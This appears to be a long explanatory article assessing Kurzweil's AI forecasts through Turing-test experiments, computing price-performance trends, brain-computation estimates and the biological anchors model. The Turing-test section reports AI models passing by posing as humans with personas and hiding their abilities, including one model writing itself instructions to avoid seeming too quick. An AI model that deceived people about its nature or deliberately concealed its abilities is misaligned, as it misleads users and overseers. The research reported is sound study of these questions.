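| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues | Segersven and Henttonen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
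| Time for questions | Two hours with each participant | 5 or 15 minutes, shared between two witnesses | No limit, about 14 minutes on average | No limit, about five questions |
| Humans compared with the machine | Three in each trial | One in each game | One in each game | One in each game |
| Judges | Three, who each question all four participants | One | One | One, who also answers questions |
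| Standard for a pass | Two of three judges say "human", and the machine ranks level with or above at least two foils | Judges do no better than chance | The machine fools judges as often as a man posing as a woman does | Judges do no better than chance |
| Outcome | No known session | Passed with a persona | Failed | Passed |

Time is the biggest difference. Conversations in the fifteen-minute games had a median of 22 messages. At the same pace, a two-hour interview would contain about 176, and the judge could give the machine full attention. The judge would have time to return to an early answer an hour later, or to try every trick that worked in San Diego. The bet lets all participants invent their life stories, so a false biography alone wouldn't show that a participant is the machine.

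If the judges can't tell the computer from the three foils and rank all four at random, the computer has a 56% chance of meeting the ranking condition. The two participants with the highest median ranks always meet it. Ties let in the third in 2/9 of trials, and the fourth as well in 1/36, so on average 2 + 2/9 + 1/36 = 2.25 of the four participants meet the condition, and the computer's chance is 2.25/4. The computer also has to persuade two of the three judges in the same trial, so a perfect imitation of an average person would fail a large share of trials. A machine that judges find more convincing than real people, as GPT-4.5 was in the short games, would do better.

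The committee could decide the bet by choosing how many trials the computer must pass. If the committee required three passes out of three, even a computer that imitated humans perfectly would probably lose.

Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029, so Kurzweil needs a test session to be held by then as well as a machine that can pass it. The experiments make Kurzweil's side look much stronger than it did in 2002, when no program could keep up an unrestricted conversation for five minutes. They don't show how a machine would do against a determined judge who has two hours to question it.

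### Can a machine talk about a life it hasn't had?

In an essay published with the bet, Kapor argued that human thought depends on having a body, senses and emotions. People constantly talk about experiences such as smelling something or being afraid, and he thought a machine that had never had them couldn't fool an intelligent judge determined to expose it. If he is right, a pass would show that the machine had something close to human experience, or a very good substitute for it.

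Kurzweil replied that emotion is part of intelligence and that machines would master it too. He also expected engineers to give machines physical or virtual bodies. He was confident largely because he believed engineers would learn to reproduce what the brain does.

Language models have no bodies, but they have learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who do. Jones and Bergen suggest this is why questions about being in love or feeling the wind on one's face were so ineffective at identifying the machine. In Finland, judges who looked for evidence of physical surroundings and sensations did no better than chance, while those who looked for a personal self, with its own memories, tastes and routines, did slightly better.

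Kapor's argument may hold up better with judges who share a particular physical experience. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Most experiments have used ordinary members of the public as judges, but Kapor had cleverer and more hostile ones in mind. The experiments have refuted his claim that a machine needs a body to seem human in a short chat, but nobody has yet tested the harder claim he bet on.

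In his 1990 paper "Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test", the cognitive scientist Robert French proposed a more precise way to expose a machine. The interrogator would ask questions whose answers depend on unconscious associations, such as how good an invented word would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. These questions have no correct answer, but people brought up in the same culture tend to give similar ratings. The interrogator would survey people in advance, then see which contestant's answers fitted the pattern. French thought only a machine that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

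He took this as an objection to the test. In his analogy, islanders who have seen nothing fly except seagulls decide that something can fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull, so they conclude that helicopters don't fly. A machine could likewise be intelligent but fail because its intelligence wasn't human, a weakness Turing had already conceded.

Zhang and colleagues tested word associations, which are similar to French's questions. Judges recognised human associations as human in 58% of trials and machine associations as machine-made in 47%, barely better than guessing. A simple statistical classifier did far better on the same material, so the machines' associations evidently differed from people's in ways that software could detect and human judges mostly couldn't. French's interrogator, who starts with survey results, is more like the classifier than the judges. His method might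 therefore still work when ordinary questioning fails, at least against the fairly old models in that study.

### Does a pass require intelligence?

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass a Turing test without thinking. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into the time allowed. After each message from the judge, the machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the next line. It would talk as well as its programmers, but Block argued that it would have the intelligence of a jukebox. Tim Maudlin uses the same idea to object to judging intelligence by behaviour.

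Nobody could build this machine because its table would be too large. If a judge sends 80 messages in two hours and could choose among only a thousand sensible ones each time, the table needs 1,000<sup>80</sup>, or 10<sup>240</sup>, conversations, while the observable universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Any real machine that passes a two-hour test has to work out replies to messages its makers never anticipated, which is much closer to what people mean by intelligence.

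That reply doesn't refute Block, whose argument requires only that such a machine be possible in principle, but it does limit how far his argument applies to real systems. A pass can be good evidence of some ability without proving it.

Turing replied to a similar objection that people also judge one another by behaviour. Nobody can check directly that anyone else thinks, and he noted that we follow the polite convention that everyone does. But we also know that other people have brains like our own. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* considers a related objection, that behaviour is weaker evidence for machines than for animals because machines don't share our biology and may be especially good at gaming tests. This objection is strongest when behaviour is used to infer consciousness. It is weaker when the question is whether a machine can do a particular job, since doing the job reliably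 shows that it can.

### Gullible judges and machines that know too much

In 2014 the organisers of an event in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and gaps in knowledge. The organisers had taken the 30% in Turing's prediction as a pass mark, though he doesn't seem to have meant it as one. Temtsin and colleagues point out that in a 1952 radio discussion Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine passed his test.

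Thirty per cent is also a very low threshold. Participants recruited through Prolific chose ELIZA over a real person as the human in 27% of games, though ELIZA mostly turns the user's words back into questions. Results like these help explain why *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) calls the Turing test a test of the observer's gullibility.

Gullibility can't fully explain the San Diego results, though. The interrogators sometimes mistook ELIZA for a human but rejected it most of the time, and they tended to pick GPT-4.5 over a real person. Some who chose ELIZA thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, because the chatbots they knew were polite. Their mistake was about how companies train chatbots, so it is weak evidence about whether they can recognise intelligence. The same machine could therefore pass one year and fail the next as people learn what to expect.

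Chatbots are no better as judges. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) reports a study in which seven chatbots spotted only three AI participants in 98 tests.

A machine can also fail by knowing too much. In San Diego, interrogators were unusually accurate when they chose a witness as the human because it didn't know something. The wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue suggests that he expected this problem. Kurzweil has also said that a machine would have to play dumb to pass. When ChatGPT 5.2 wrote its own instructions for the Finnish test, it included directions to seem like an ordinary person, not to aim at being intelligent or helpful, and to avoid understanding things too quickly.

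The test is an awkward milestone for human-level AI because it rewards a machine for hiding abilities that a forecaster would want to count. The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that it gave researchers the wrong goal, since a program could succeed only by deceiving people. They wanted machines that extend human abilities, and such machines have no reason to imitate human limitations.

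Jones and Bergen now describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness more than of intelligence. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* accepts that machines have passed the test as Turing first conceived it, but treats the result as one piece of evidence among many. The persona results support that cautious reading. GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games with basic instructions and 73% with fuller ones that advised it on how to sound like a shy teenager. The added advice doubled its score without changing its knowledge or reasoning ability.

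## How fast has computing become cheaper?

Computing price-performance, the amount of computing that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, has doubled about every 18 months on average since the 1940s. The pace has varied a lot from decade to decade. The price-performance of AI chips has recently doubled slightly more slowly, about every 20 months.

### Kurzweil's curve

For his chart, Kurzweil divides the calculations per second of a leading computer of the year by its price in constant dollars, as he explained in Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*. The version in *The Singularity is Nearer* runs from 1939 to 2023 and shows the "best achieved" price-performance. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so each step up multiplies the value by ten and steady doubling appears as a straight line. On an ordinary axis, everything before the last few years would look flat.

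The first machine, from Germany, did 0.000007 calculations per second per dollar, or one calculation per second for about $143,000. In a 2024 talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil put a recent Google computer at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar and a new Nvidia chip at half a trillion.

He often describes the total increase as 75-quadrillion-fold. On Science Friday he gave that figure for a machine doing 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, but that would be a 19-quadrillion-fold gain. The Nvidia chip gives about 71 quadrillion, which is close to his figure given how roughly he states the starting value. The mix-up barely affects the growth rate, since a 75-quadrillion-fold gain is about 56 doublings, or one every 18 months over 85 years, while a 19-quadrillion-fold gain is about 54 doublings, or one every 19 months.

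Other figures in the book are similar. A 2.8-billion-fold gain between 1969 and 2016 equals a doubling every 18 months, and an 11,200-fold gain since 2005 equals one every 16 months. All of these rates are slower than the yearly doubling he has claimed for the cloud. Doubling every 16 months produces about a 180-fold gain in a decade, compared with about 1,000-fold for yearly doubling.

### The law of accelerating returns

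Kurzweil's explanation for the curve is that each generation of technology provides the tools for making the next. Engineers use computers to design better computers, for example. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, put this into a simple model. Let V be price-performance and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computers improve in proportion to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to how good computers are:

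- V = aW
- dW/dt = bV

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. The solution is W = W<sub>0</sub>e<sup>abt</sup>, so knowledge and price-performance both grow exponentially, doubling every (ln 2)/(ab) years.

He then adds spending on computing, N, which also grows exponentially. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the total amount of computing in use, so dW/dt = bNV. This produces double-exponential growth, in which the doubling time keeps getting shorter. The acceleration comes entirely from N, so if spending levelled off, the model would return to ordinary exponential growth.

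Because of an algebra error, the essay's final formula has time squared in the exponent, which accelerates more slowly than a double exponential. But the curve Kurzweil fitted to 49 twentieth-century machines is a true double exponential. It implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, two years in 1950, 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023. Neither formula ever becomes infinite. In *The Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil noted that some equations do, such as one in which knowledge grows in proportion to its own square. He preferred the double exponential because it fitted the data and because infinite knowledge seemed implausible given finite matter and energy.

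Kurzweil's later data do not show the acceleration he predicted. In 2001 he thought price-performance was already doubling every year, and forecast 20 quadrillion calculations per second for $1,000 by about 2023. He was counting the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he expected to be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. His 2024 chart shows about 130 trillion for $1,000, roughly one-ninetieth of his forecast after adjusting for inflation. In 2012 he still wrote that the trend was speeding up, but by 2024 he was calling it "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means steady exponential growth.

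The law also includes the claim that a new basic way of building computers takes over when the old one runs out of room for improvement. Kurzweil calls each of these ways a paradigm and counts five so far: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, which belongs to the fifth, is the observation by Intel co-founder Gordon Moore that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. He put the interval at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

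### Independent measurements

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compiled speeds and prices for a much larger set of 253 devices. He measured computing power relative to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He counted running costs as well as the purchase price. The table converts his rates of price decline into doubling times for price-performance.

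| Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 14 months |

Nordhaus's average rate for the whole period after 1945 also amounts to a doubling about every 18 months, so his estimate for the era of electronic computers is close to Kurzweil's.

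Kurzweil and Nordhaus disagree about how fast computing became cheaper before electronic computers. In his essay, Kurzweil says price-performance doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, and in his 2024 book he traces the trend back to at least the 1880s. Nordhaus found that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan in four contests out of five. Nordhaus warns that his early data are crude, with estimates for some machines differing by a factor of three. But doubling every three years would have produced a thousandfold gain between 1910 and 1940, far too large for errors of that size to hide. The trend therefore seems to have begun with electronic computers, which weakens Kurzweil's case that it follows from a general law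 of evolution.

The table also shows that forecasts depend heavily on the period they extrapolate from. A forecaster projecting the previous decade's pace would have expected a thousandfold gain to take 32 years if forecasting in 1985, but nine years if forecasting in 1995.

For recent AI hardware, the research group Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49% more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. Three years of data covering one such switch can't establish a long-term rate, but a comparison over a longer period gives a similar result. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016,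 which means a doubling about every 21 months.

A thousandfold gain would take about 15 years at 18 months per doubling and 25 years at 30 months, which would be 2041 or 2051 counting from the end of 2026. Epoch AI's confidence interval alone spans 14 to 23 years. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues that analyses finding doubling times of two to three years are a poor guide to the future, because the trend on Kurzweil's chart has continued for more than a century. Nordhaus's results weaken this argument because they show no such trend before 1945 and include a later decade when the doubling time was more than three years.

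### Did Kurzweil choose convenient machines?

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* argues that Kurzweil seems to have cherry-picked his examples. A chart of the best machines does leave out nearly everything people bought. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023), which updates the curve, acknowledges that thousands of points below the line are not shown, including every Intel chip of the previous 13 years. The defence is that the chart is meant to show the most computing anyone could get for a dollar, so ordinary machines don't belong on it.

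Plotting only selected machines is reasonable as long as the same rule is used to choose them every year. Nordhaus found the same post-war average with about five times as many machines, so selection can't account for that average. It might explain why Kurzweil sees a smooth trend before 1945 and Nordhaus doesn't.

In Epoch AI's data, the best chip, Google's TPU v6e, offers about 2.6 times the performance per dollar of the average chip bought in late 2025, a lead of only a little over two years of progress. The real gap is smaller, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays to have them made, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit.

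Kurzweil has also made much broader claims. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* quotes him as writing that "every aspect of information and information technology" is growing exponentially. A single counterexample would refute that statement, but his forecast of human-level AI relies mainly on the narrower claim about computing.

### Peak speed and usable speed

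Most modern figures use a chip's theoretical peak speed, which real programs rarely reach because the processor often has to wait for data from memory or other chips. This doesn't affect the growth rate if programs always achieve the same share of the peak, say 40%. But if memory improves more slowly than processors and that share falls, figures based on peak speed will overstate progress.

Performance per dollar also depends on the precision of the numbers, because chips work faster with shorter, less exact ones, which are good enough for much of AI. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers throughout, so it may understate what a dollar buys for AI training. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't raise a chip's score. With eight-bit numbers, Epoch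 AI's average for late 2025 comes to 175 billion operations per second per dollar, close to the 130 billion on Kurzweil's chart for 2023.

Nordhaus tried to avoid the problem by using tests of performance on set tasks, but these disagreed as well. For the same 30 machines over 11 months, one test showed improvement of 24% a year and another 38%. To check the long-run total, a colleague timed a personal computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on Nordhaus's index. Errors in the individual tests had evidently not built up over the decades, at least for arithmetic.

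### S-curves and the slowing of Moore's law

The physicist Theodore Modis objects that nothing grows exponentially for ever. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, described by the logistic equation:

X(t) = M / (1 + e<sup>−α(t − t₀)</sup>)

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ the midpoint and α the steepness. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the equation reduces to an exponential. The two curves don't differ by 15% until growth has reached 13% of the ceiling. By then less than an eightfold increase remains, or about three more doublings at the old pace. A forecaster using noisy data might therefore get only a few years' warning that the trend was ending.

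Modis also tried to estimate how much growth was left. He assumed that a technology can't seriously affect society until it reaches about a tenth of its ceiling, just as a seedling less than a tenth of a tree's final height is easily eaten or trampled. He concluded from his examples that the trends behind the singularity could grow at most about fourteenfold after they start to matter. AI chips have since passed that limit, with the 37-fold gain between 2016 and 2025. His method for locating ceilings therefore failed in this case, though his general point about them still holds.

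In a reply printed with the chapter by Modis, Kurzweil agreed that each paradigm follows an S-curve and said his book had made the same point. He argued that a series of S-curves, each starting as the last one flattens, can add up to an exponential. Modis answers that the series as a whole follows a larger S-curve. Kurzweil accepts that there are physical limits but calculates that they still allow further improvement by a factor of trillions. This is a calculation of what is physically possible, not of how quickly engineers can get there or at what cost.

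The slowing of Moore's law should be a good test of whether new paradigms arrive on time. Transistor counts and price-performance can diverge. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computer performance grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law would indicate. Since then, as transistors have shrunk more slowly, chip designers have compensated partly by building circuits specifically for the arithmetic that neural networks use. *Moore's Law over 125 Years* treats the moves from general-purpose processors to graphics chips, and then to chips designed for AI, as the latest of many such shifts.

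But all of these are still silicon integrated circuits, so they fall within Kurzweil's fifth paradigm. If every new chip design counts as a paradigm, his claim becomes almost impossible to disprove. Three-dimensional circuits have only partly taken over. Manufacturers stack memory chips, but according to lecture slides from Stanford, building in three dimensions within a single chip isn't practical because of the processing steps involved. A chip already devoted almost entirely to one kind of arithmetic also has little left to gain from further specialisation. The curve has continued through the slowdown so far without the successor Kurzweil predicted, but it may need one to last another twenty years.

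### Energy, factories and spending

Electricity isn't yet a large part of the price of computing. An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts, so running it constantly for five years at eight cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,450, compared with a 2025 purchase price of $26,000. Supplying enough power for all the chips is a harder problem. By January 2026, the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

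AI's demand for energy has been growing much faster than the rate Kurzweil gave for solar and wind power. He told Science Friday that they were doubling every four years and could meet all our needs within about ten. In Epoch AI's data, the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter rose about 40-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. At the rate of improvement in Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, the energy per operation would have fallen by a factor of about 2.5 over that time. If the chips sold followed that trend, the power needed by each quarter's new chips rose about 16-fold, doubling about every eight months.

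Computing can also become more expensive when factories fall behind demand, even while the technology improves. Blockworks' *Friday Charts* reported in 2026 that the price of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, had risen tenfold in a year. Epoch AI's series would miss much of the effect of such a shortage, because it stops at the end of 2025 and leaves out the rest of the server.

Most of the 40-fold rise came from higher spending. Inflation-adjusted spending on AI chips rose 16-fold, from about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025. Price-performance, the amount of computing each dollar buys, improved only 2.5-fold. Forecasters need to distinguish the two because a company willing to spend billions can get a given amount of computing many years before it becomes cheap. Moravec's condition, a humanlike machine for about $1,000, depends only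 on price-performance, but the date of the first human-level system, whatever its price, also depends on spending. Forecasters therefore also track growth in the computing used to train AI.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. At the same pace, two more 16-fold increases would take about five and a half years and bring it to roughly $60 trillion a year, about half of current world output. Long before then, growth in computing would have to depend more on cheaper chips. Kurzweil's equations imply that chips would improve more slowly too, because in his model rising spending makes progress accelerate.

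## How much computing does a brain do, and is matching it enough?

In the most thorough review of the question, Joseph Carlsmith estimated that a computer would need roughly 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second to match the human brain. If the price of computing keeps falling at the recent rate, forecasts based on the two ends of that range would be about 22 years apart. Fast enough hardware is also not enough for human-level AI, because someone has to find software that makes good use of it.

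### Scaling up from the retina

In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand its function better than that of most of the brain. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals changes in light across one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes about ten million detections of edges or movement a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so Moravec estimated that matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

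The last step assumes that brain tissue everywhere does as much computing for its size as the retina does. The estimate depends heavily on this assumption. In the 1980s, Moravec started with the same billion operations for the retina but scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size, and got 10<sup>13</sup>. The retina figure also depends partly on how efficient programmers' code was. If one of them had found a way to detect an edge with ten instructions instead of 100, Moravec's estimate for the brain would have fallen tenfold.

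Moravec checked his estimate against chess. When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, it ran at the equivalent of three trillion instructions per second, about a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-even match seemed to support the estimate. The support is weak because many other fractions would have seemed just as plausible. By the same reasoning, a clerk who takes 80 seconds to multiply two five-digit numbers, as in Nordhaus's comparison, is using less than a quadrillionth of the brain's estimated capacity.

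### Counting connections

Kurzweil reached his first estimates by counting synapses, the connections through which neurons signal each other. In his 2001 essay, he assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and 200 calculations per second per connection. The product is 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>, the "20 million billion calculations per second" that he gives in Edge's *The Singularity*.

The 200 is close to the fastest that a neuron can fire, and most neurons fire far less often. Carlsmith put the average at between 0.1 and 1 signal per second. Changing that one number reduces the answer a thousandfold:

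| | Fast firing | Slow firing |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10<sup>11</sup> | 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Connections per neuron | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Signals per connection per second | 200 | 0.2 |
| Operations per signal | 1 | 1 |
| **Operations per second** | **2 × 10<sup>16</sup>** | **2 × 10<sup>13</sup>** |

The number of operations per signal is just as uncertain. One operation is enough if a synapse only adds a fixed amount to the next neuron's activity, but not if its chemistry does something more complicated that matters for thought. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil used 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second for reproducing what the brain does. He used 10<sup>19</sup> for copying a particular person's brain, which he thought would take about a thousand calculations per signal.

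By 2024 he had accepted the lower firing rates and was using 10<sup>14</sup>, while allowing that the true figure might be 10<sup>13</sup>. On Science Friday that year he mentioned an even lower figure, a trillion (10<sup>12</sup>), which is 1/20,000 of the one in his 2001 essay. His date for human-level AI didn't change over the same period.

### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough to do tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, and compared four ways of getting an answer:

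- The mechanistic method adds up the cost of simulating the brain's parts in as much detail as the tasks require. With 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> signals crossing synapses each second and 1 to 100 operations for each, it gives 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s.
- The functional method finds a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, then scales up, as Moravec did. Carlsmith also considered the visual cortex, comparing it with programs that recognise images.
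- The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second.
- The communication method compares how much information moves around inside a brain and inside a computer. Carlsmith considered it the least developed of the four.

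He concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be needed. None of the methods establishes the minimum computing needed. Evolution may have built the brain wastefully, in which case a better design could do the same work with much less computing.

The table converts the range into dates when $1,000, Moravec's target price, would buy enough chips. It starts from Epoch AI's late-2025 average of 175 billion operations per second per dollar and assumes that this figure doubles every 20 months.

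| Computing needed | Cost of the chips in late 2025 | Year the cost reaches $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | $57 | 2019 |
| 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | $5,700 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | $570,000 | 2041 |

Kurzweil's 2029 is near the middle of this table, but the same trend with another defensible brain estimate can support a date a decade earlier or later. Matching the brain's computing may also not be enough. If the first row's estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> is right, a home computer in 2019 could have matched a brain's computing, but nobody had software that would have made it perform like one.

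### Who supplies the software?

Kurzweil has long acknowledged this gap. He told Edge that the hardware forecast was widely accepted and that the controversial question was whether the software would be ready. He argued that knowledge of the brain was "also growing exponentially", with scanners getting sharper and researchers already building working models of some brain regions. In 2005, he expected that by the mid-2020s engineers would have learned enough from the brain to reproduce human intelligence in software.

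Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), published in *MIT Technology Review*. They argued that understanding gets harder as it gets deeper, because each new level of detail calls for more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. They called this the complexity brake. Breakthroughs in neuroscience also come at irregular intervals, and some force researchers to rethink what they believed they had settled. Such progress does not support a forecast based on steady doubling.

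They thought the brain was an especially bad case. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they wrote that evolution had shaped every structure for a particular purpose, so the brain is "not like a computer, with billions of identical transistors". They also didn't think a detailed scan would avoid the problem. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared the brain to a bird and said nobody could simulate the bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

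Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month. He argued that the brain's structures can't each have their own design, because the genome is too small to hold the plans. He estimated that the genome compresses to about 50 million bytes, perhaps half of which concern the brain, while the brain has at least 100 trillion connections. He concluded that much of the brain must consist of a few patterns repeated many times, and that researchers need to understand only those patterns. He also pointed out that software was improving quickly. Over 15 years, computers had become 43 million times faster at solving one production-planning problem, with better processors contributing a factor of 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000.

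The genome argument shows that the instructions for building a brain are compact, but not that they are easy to understand, since a short program can behave in ways that take years to work out. An adult brain also contains what its owner has learned, which isn't in the genome. The planning example supports Kurzweil's case better, because it shows software advancing on a hard problem without help from neuroscience. But it is only one example, and researchers could easily measure their progress on it, which nobody could do for general intelligence.

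AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* sets out the premises of Allen and Greaves's original article and finds too little evidence to decide between the two sides. Even if progress is slow and there is a long way to go, researchers won't necessarily miss a particular date. To show that they will, Allen and Greaves would have needed some measure of how far there is to go and how fast research is progressing.

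### What deep learning changed

According to AI Impacts, Allen and Greaves considered three sources for the software: a scientific understanding of the brain, a copy of a brain, and an equivalent that engineers build from scratch. They expected the complexity brake to slow all three. Building from scratch has advanced far more than they expected.

Deep learning borrowed a general idea from the brain, a network of simple units that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. Most of what came later owes little to neuroscience. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, names four drivers of recent progress:

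- pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task;
- test-time compute, the extra computing a model uses to reason before it answers;
- agent scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps.

None of these required a detailed map of the brain. Engineers also don't fully understand how the resulting models work, so it is evidently possible to build a capable system without the deep theory of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary. Their bird example can be used against their argument, because aircraft designers never had to simulate a bird.

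The software arrived at about the time Kurzweil predicted, but not by the route he described. His point about the genome does have a parallel in language models, whose training code is short and whose abilities come mostly from data. Neuroscience may still help develop the abilities that are still missing, such as storing new long-term memories, which GPT-5 could not do.

Deep learning also changed what forecasters need to estimate, from the computing needed to run a model to the computing needed to train it, which is far greater. A brain working at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations. OpenAI used about twenty times that to train GPT-4, which fell far short of human level. But if the brain needs 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, 32 years comes to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and GPT-4's training used only a fifth of that.

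The software might also arrive later than the hardware. Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement How Soon* considers the case where someone discovers the "secret sauce" of AI when brain-scale computing is already cheap and plentiful. AI could then go from far below human level to a large number of human-level machines in a short time, and no one could have predicted when from the hardware trend.

### The biological anchors model

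In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built the most detailed forecast of this kind, estimating when someone will be able to afford to train "transformative AI". In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined this as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. An AI that matched people at intellectual work would probably do that, but the definition is based on economic effects rather than human ability.

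The model begins with the computing needed to run the AI. Cotra took Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and assumed that an artificial network would be less efficient than a brain, which raised it to about 10<sup>16</sup>. She then asked how much computing it would take to train such a network with the methods of 2020. In simplified form:

training compute = F × H × D

Here F is the number of operations needed to run the network for one second, D is the number of examples it must learn from, and H is the horizon, the number of seconds of activity needed to find out whether the network did well on one example. Predicting the next word has a horizon of about a second, while the horizon for running a company might be years. If F is 10<sup>16</sup> and D is, for illustration, 10<sup>14</sup>, training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations when H is one second and 10<sup>35</sup>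 when H is a day, or roughly 10<sup>5</sup> seconds.

Since nobody knew the right horizon, or whether this was the right approach at all, Cotra used several "anchors" and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would take | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | About as much computing as a brain does by adulthood | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
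| Medium horizon | The same network with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and very slow feedback | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computing done by animals' nervous systems during the evolution of humans | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that even the evolution anchor, at more than 10<sup>40</sup> operations, is too low. Each anchor is a spread of possible values, so the weighted total gives a probability for every level of training compute.

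Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every two and a half. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach a billion dollars by 2025 and then double every two years, until it hit a ceiling of about 1% of the economy. These trends determine the largest training run that someone could afford in any given year. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by then is the probability that training it requires no more computing than that run provides.

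Scott Alexander (2022) reports in *Biological Anchors* that the result was a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Because the model counts powers of ten, the forecast depends at least as much on growth rates as on the estimate of the brain's computing, and the assumed growth rates turned out to be wrong.

### Do brains tell us anything about AI dates?

In a 2021 essay, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power. He argued that human-level AI doesn't require a fixed amount of computing, because the amount depends on what designers know, and they won't build a mind the way evolution did. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power too differently for that comparison to predict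 a date, and he thought the same was true of comparing their operations.

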